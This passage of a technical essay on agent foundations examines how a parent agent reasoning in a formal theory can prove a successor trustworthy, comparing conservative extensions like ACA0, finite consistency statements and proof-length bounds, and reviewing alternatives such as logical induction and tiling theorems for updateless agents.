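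This method does not extend to goals of the form "never do X". The corresponding statement would be that every Π1 sentence with a C0-proof of at most L symbols is true. Con(C1) is a Π1 sentence whose C0-proof is probably a few pages long. If L were larger than that, the successor could derive Con(C1) and would have all of C0, which exceeds the limit on what a parent can approve. With Sound(C0, L), the successor can turn a C0-proof of "X never happens" into a proof of "X does not happen before time K", for any K with a short definition, but an agent whose goal has no deadline cannot act on such a proof.

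### Adding sets of numbers

A parent can also give its successor a richer language, such as that of ACA0, a theory about both numbers and sets of numbers. *Classical Predicative Logic-Enriched Type Theories* (2009) lists its axioms, which are the basic facts about addition and multiplication, induction for every set, and the principle that every condition expressible without quantifying over sets defines a set.

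ACA0 is a conservative extension of PA. Any model of PA becomes a model of ACA0 if we add as sets exactly the collections that formulas of arithmetic define in it, and this leaves the numbers unchanged. Another proof of conservativity transforms ACA0-proofs into PA-proofs step by step, and PA can formalize that proof.

An agent that reasons in C0 can therefore trust a successor that reasons in C1 + ACA0. If that theory were inconsistent, ACA0 would prove that the trust axiom of C1 is false. The trust axiom is a sentence about numbers, so PA would prove this too, and C1 would be inconsistent. Since C0 proves Con(C1), it also proves Con(C1 + ACA0). A parent in the soundness chain can similarly prove the soundness schema for S1 + ACA0 for all sentences about numbers.

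ACA0 can come close to proving the consistency of PA. Enayat (2025), in *The Mostowski Bridge*, explains a construction that Andrzej Mostowski found in 1950 for set theory and that also works for ACA0. Applied to C1, it runs as follows:

1. Call a number k reachable if some set correctly sorts all arithmetical sentences with at most k levels of nesting into true and false.
2. The number 0 is reachable. If k is reachable, so is k + 1, because a formula can define the set for k + 1 from the set for k.
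3. If k is reachable, C1 has no contradiction of at most k symbols. The axioms of C1 are true, the rules preserve truth, and ACA0 can use induction along the proof because the sorting set is available.

ACA0 cannot use its induction axiom to conclude that every number is reachable, because "k is reachable" means that a certain set exists, and the axiom does not cover conditions of that kind. That conclusion would prove Con(C1). Enayat attributes the corresponding gap in set theory to the same lack of induction.

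The successor can count up from 0 to show that a particular number N is reachable, but this takes N steps. A method associated with Robert Solovay is much faster. In this method, a number x is good if adding 2^x to any reachable number gives a reachable number.

- The number 0 is good, because adding 2^0 is adding 1.
- If x is good, so is x + 1, because adding 2^(x+1) is the same as adding 2^x twice.
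- If x is good, 2^x is reachable, because it is the result of adding 2^x to 0.

After a hundred short steps, the successor has proved that 100 is good. It follows that 2^100 is reachable, and therefore that C1 has no contradiction of at most 2^100 symbols. The proof consists of a fixed argument and those hundred steps, so a machine could easily write it, and the successor presses the button.

Good numbers have the same property the method required of reachable numbers, since 0 is good and x + 1 is good whenever x is. The successor can therefore apply the method again with "good" in place of "reachable", and each further round adds another exponential. After n rounds, it proves Con(C1, N), where N is a tower of n twos. The formulas double in length at each round if written carelessly, but more economical ways of writing them keep the length of the whole proof polynomial in n. In C1, a proof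 of the same statement has at least a fixed power of N symbols. Pudlák describes this large speed-up from a conservative extension.

Unlike Sound(C0, L), this extension also helps with some permanent goals. Solovay (2002), in *ACA, Conservativeness, Speed-up, etc*, quotes Harvey Friedman's example of the fragment of PA with induction only up to complexity level n. PA needs at least n bits to prove this fragment consistent. For level 2^n it therefore needs at least 2^n bits, while ACA0 can prove the same statement in a small constant times n bits. These consistency statements cover proofs of every length, so they are proper Π1 sentences. C1 already proves Con(PA), so it has short proofs of Friedman's own sentences, but the method carries over to the corresponding fragments of C1.

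### The enlarged theories as a chain

Every generation can use a theory with sets. Cₙ + ACA0 contains Cₙ, so it proves Con(Cₙ₊₁) and, by the conservativity argument, Con(Cₙ₊₁ + ACA0). C0 + ACA0, C1 + ACA0, C2 + ACA0 and so on therefore form a descending chain in which each theory proves the next one consistent. They are all consistent, because each is a conservative extension of the corresponding theory in Fallenstein's chain. The only addition to each approval proof is a fixed argument about ACA0.

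If the parent reasons in plain C0, its successor can have shorter proofs of some sentences than the parent does. One example is the sentence "if C1 is consistent, then C0 has no contradiction of at most N symbols", where N is a tower of n twos. C1 + ACA0 proves it in a number of symbols polynomial in n, by assuming Con(C1) and applying the method above to C0. C0 has no short proof of it, because C0 has a short proof of Con(C1), and the two together would give a short proof of Con(C0, N), which the lower bound rules out. A parent can therefore trust a successor that reasons much faster than the parent on some questions.

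The successor still cannot match its parent on Con(C1, N) when N is extremely large. The step-by-step conversion of ACA0-proofs into PA-proofs uses cut elimination, which removes detours from proofs. It turns a proof of m symbols into one whose length is at most about a tower of m twos. If N is a tower of 2^100 twos, a proof of Con(C1, N) in C1 + ACA0 therefore has at least roughly 2^100 symbols. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, uses formulas of the kind that define good numbers to show that such growth is sometimes unavoidable.

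The table compares the successor theories, ignoring constants. The third column is for C1 plus Con(C1, N), where N is a tower of 2^100 twos.

| Sentence | Proof in C1 | C1 with the added axiom | C1 + ACA0 | Parent C0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 has no contradiction of at most 2^100 symbols | At least 10^26 symbols | Short | Short | Short |
| The same for a tower of 2^100 twos | At least a fixed power of the tower | Short | At least 10^30 symbols | Short |
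| The successor's own theory has no contradiction of at most 2^100 symbols | At least 10^26 symbols | At least 10^26 symbols | At least 10^26 symbols | Short |

A parent can both add sets and hand over finite consistency statements, because the argument for handing over a Δ0 sentence works for C1 + ACA0 as well as for C1.

A conservative extension is useful only if the parent can prove that it is safe, which can be hard. *Lévy–Montague reflection is Π^1_1-conservative over WKL_0* (Pakhomov, 2026) adds a strong principle about sets to WKL0, a theory of numbers and sets with much less induction than PA. The resulting theory proves no sentences of the form "for every x, some y passes a finite check" beyond those provable in PRA, a theory much weaker than PA. However, Pakhomov's proof requires PRA plus the assumption that full second-order arithmetic proves only true Σ1 sentences. A parent whose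 theory does not prove this assumption could not use Pakhomov's argument to approve a successor with the new principle, even though the principle is harmless.

A parent can also strengthen the successor's theory too much. Instead of sets, it could give the successor a predicate for arithmetical truth. Enayat reports that adding such a predicate to PA, with the usual rules for "not", "or" and "some", gives a theory that is conservative over PA, even with an axiom that all of PA's induction axioms are true. But if the rules are combined with an axiom that anything provable from true sentences is true, the theory proves Con(PA), so it is not conservative and the parent cannot use conservativity to approve it.

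### What the successor cannot recover

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem applies to every successor theory T′ that a parent can prove consistent. Because the parent's theory proves Con(T′) and T′ does not, no computable function bounds the length of the successor's shortest proofs of its own theorems in terms of the length of the parent's. This holds for C1 with any finite list of added theorems, for C1 + ACA0 and for any other method that leaves the parent's criterion unchanged. Such additions to T′ change which sentences have these long proofs, but some always remain.

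The successor also cannot recover everything that the parent failed to foresee. Sound(C0, L) covers future discoveries only if they are Δ0 sentences with C0-proofs of at most L symbols. If someone later finds a C0-proof that a machine will never fail, and the proof depends on Con(C1), the successor can conclude only that the machine will not fail up to some fixed time. The proof may rely on an idea that nobody had when the parent chose what to hand over.

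### Standards of trust other than proof

Each method so far requires the parent to prove its successor trustworthy. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes relaxing this requirement, so that an agent's belief in the soundness of its logic L, held outside L, is enough. Parent and successor could then use the same logic and have the same short proofs.

A commenter objected that such an agent reasons in a stronger system, L′, and can trust only agents that use L. The author replied that both agents have the additional belief but accept only proofs in L. The commenter answered that the parent then cannot justify delegating anything, since the justification is not a proof in L. The author regards the guarantee that a successor will act as promised as a separate problem, but a parent needs that guarantee before it builds a successor, so the commenter's objection seems right. The discussion does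 not address proof length. If L′ is L plus the soundness schema for L, the gap in proof length between parent and successor is the same as on one rung of the ladder.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) changes the logic of belief instead. The proof of Löb's theorem uses the principle that □χ implies □□χ. For beliefs, this means that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach drops this principle for knowledge and belief, but keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. In one of the paper's two logics, an agent can believe φ only if its beliefs are consistent with its knowing φ.

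Dropping the principle does not help an agent that acts on proofs in a theory containing PA, because the principle is a theorem about provability in such a theory. Ahrenbach wants the logics to apply to agents that can reason about self-referential sentences, but this leads to a contradiction. Let δ be equivalent to "the agent does not know δ". If the agent knew δ, then δ would be true and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know δ, which makes δ true. This proves δ, and in Ahrenbach's logics agents know everything that the logic proves, so the agent does know δ. Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963, and it does not use the principle that Ahrenbach drops. Ahrenbach's paper does not discuss proof length.

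Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces proof with probability. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes. By definition, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor comes to trust its own future judgments. Roughly, conditional on later giving φ a probability above p, it now gives φ a probability of at least about p.

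Of these alternatives, logical induction bears most directly on proof length. For any computable function f and any consistent theory T whose axioms a program can list, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to Con(T, f(n)) on day n tends to 1. The inductor can therefore become confident in finite consistency statements whose proofs are too long for anyone to write. However, the theorem does not determine how many days this takes, and Demski notes that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Accepting high probability instead of proof also brings back the accumulating risk that led Yudkowsky to ask for proof.

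Demski and two co-authors proved a tiling theorem for agents that maximise expected utility. Their agents are updateless, which means that they choose the response they would have wanted to commit to before they observed anything. The theorem states that such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself, under assumptions that include the following:

- Each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation.
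- A modification has the same value as behaving in the modified way without being modified.
- The agent knows that its later choices will follow the same decision rule, though not which actions they will be.
- The agent expects its later choice of the best action to be worth at least as much as the best action really is.

Demski et al. consider the last assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move. The theorem does not address proof length, because it takes the agent's probabilities as given without accounting for the work of computing them.

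*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace the last assumption with conditions on how the agent learns within a time budget. Under these conditions and some assumptions about the environment, the average advantage the agent sees in modifying itself tends to zero over many rounds. The result accounts for limited computing time, but it does not bound the number of rounds the agent needs or consider proofs or their lengths.
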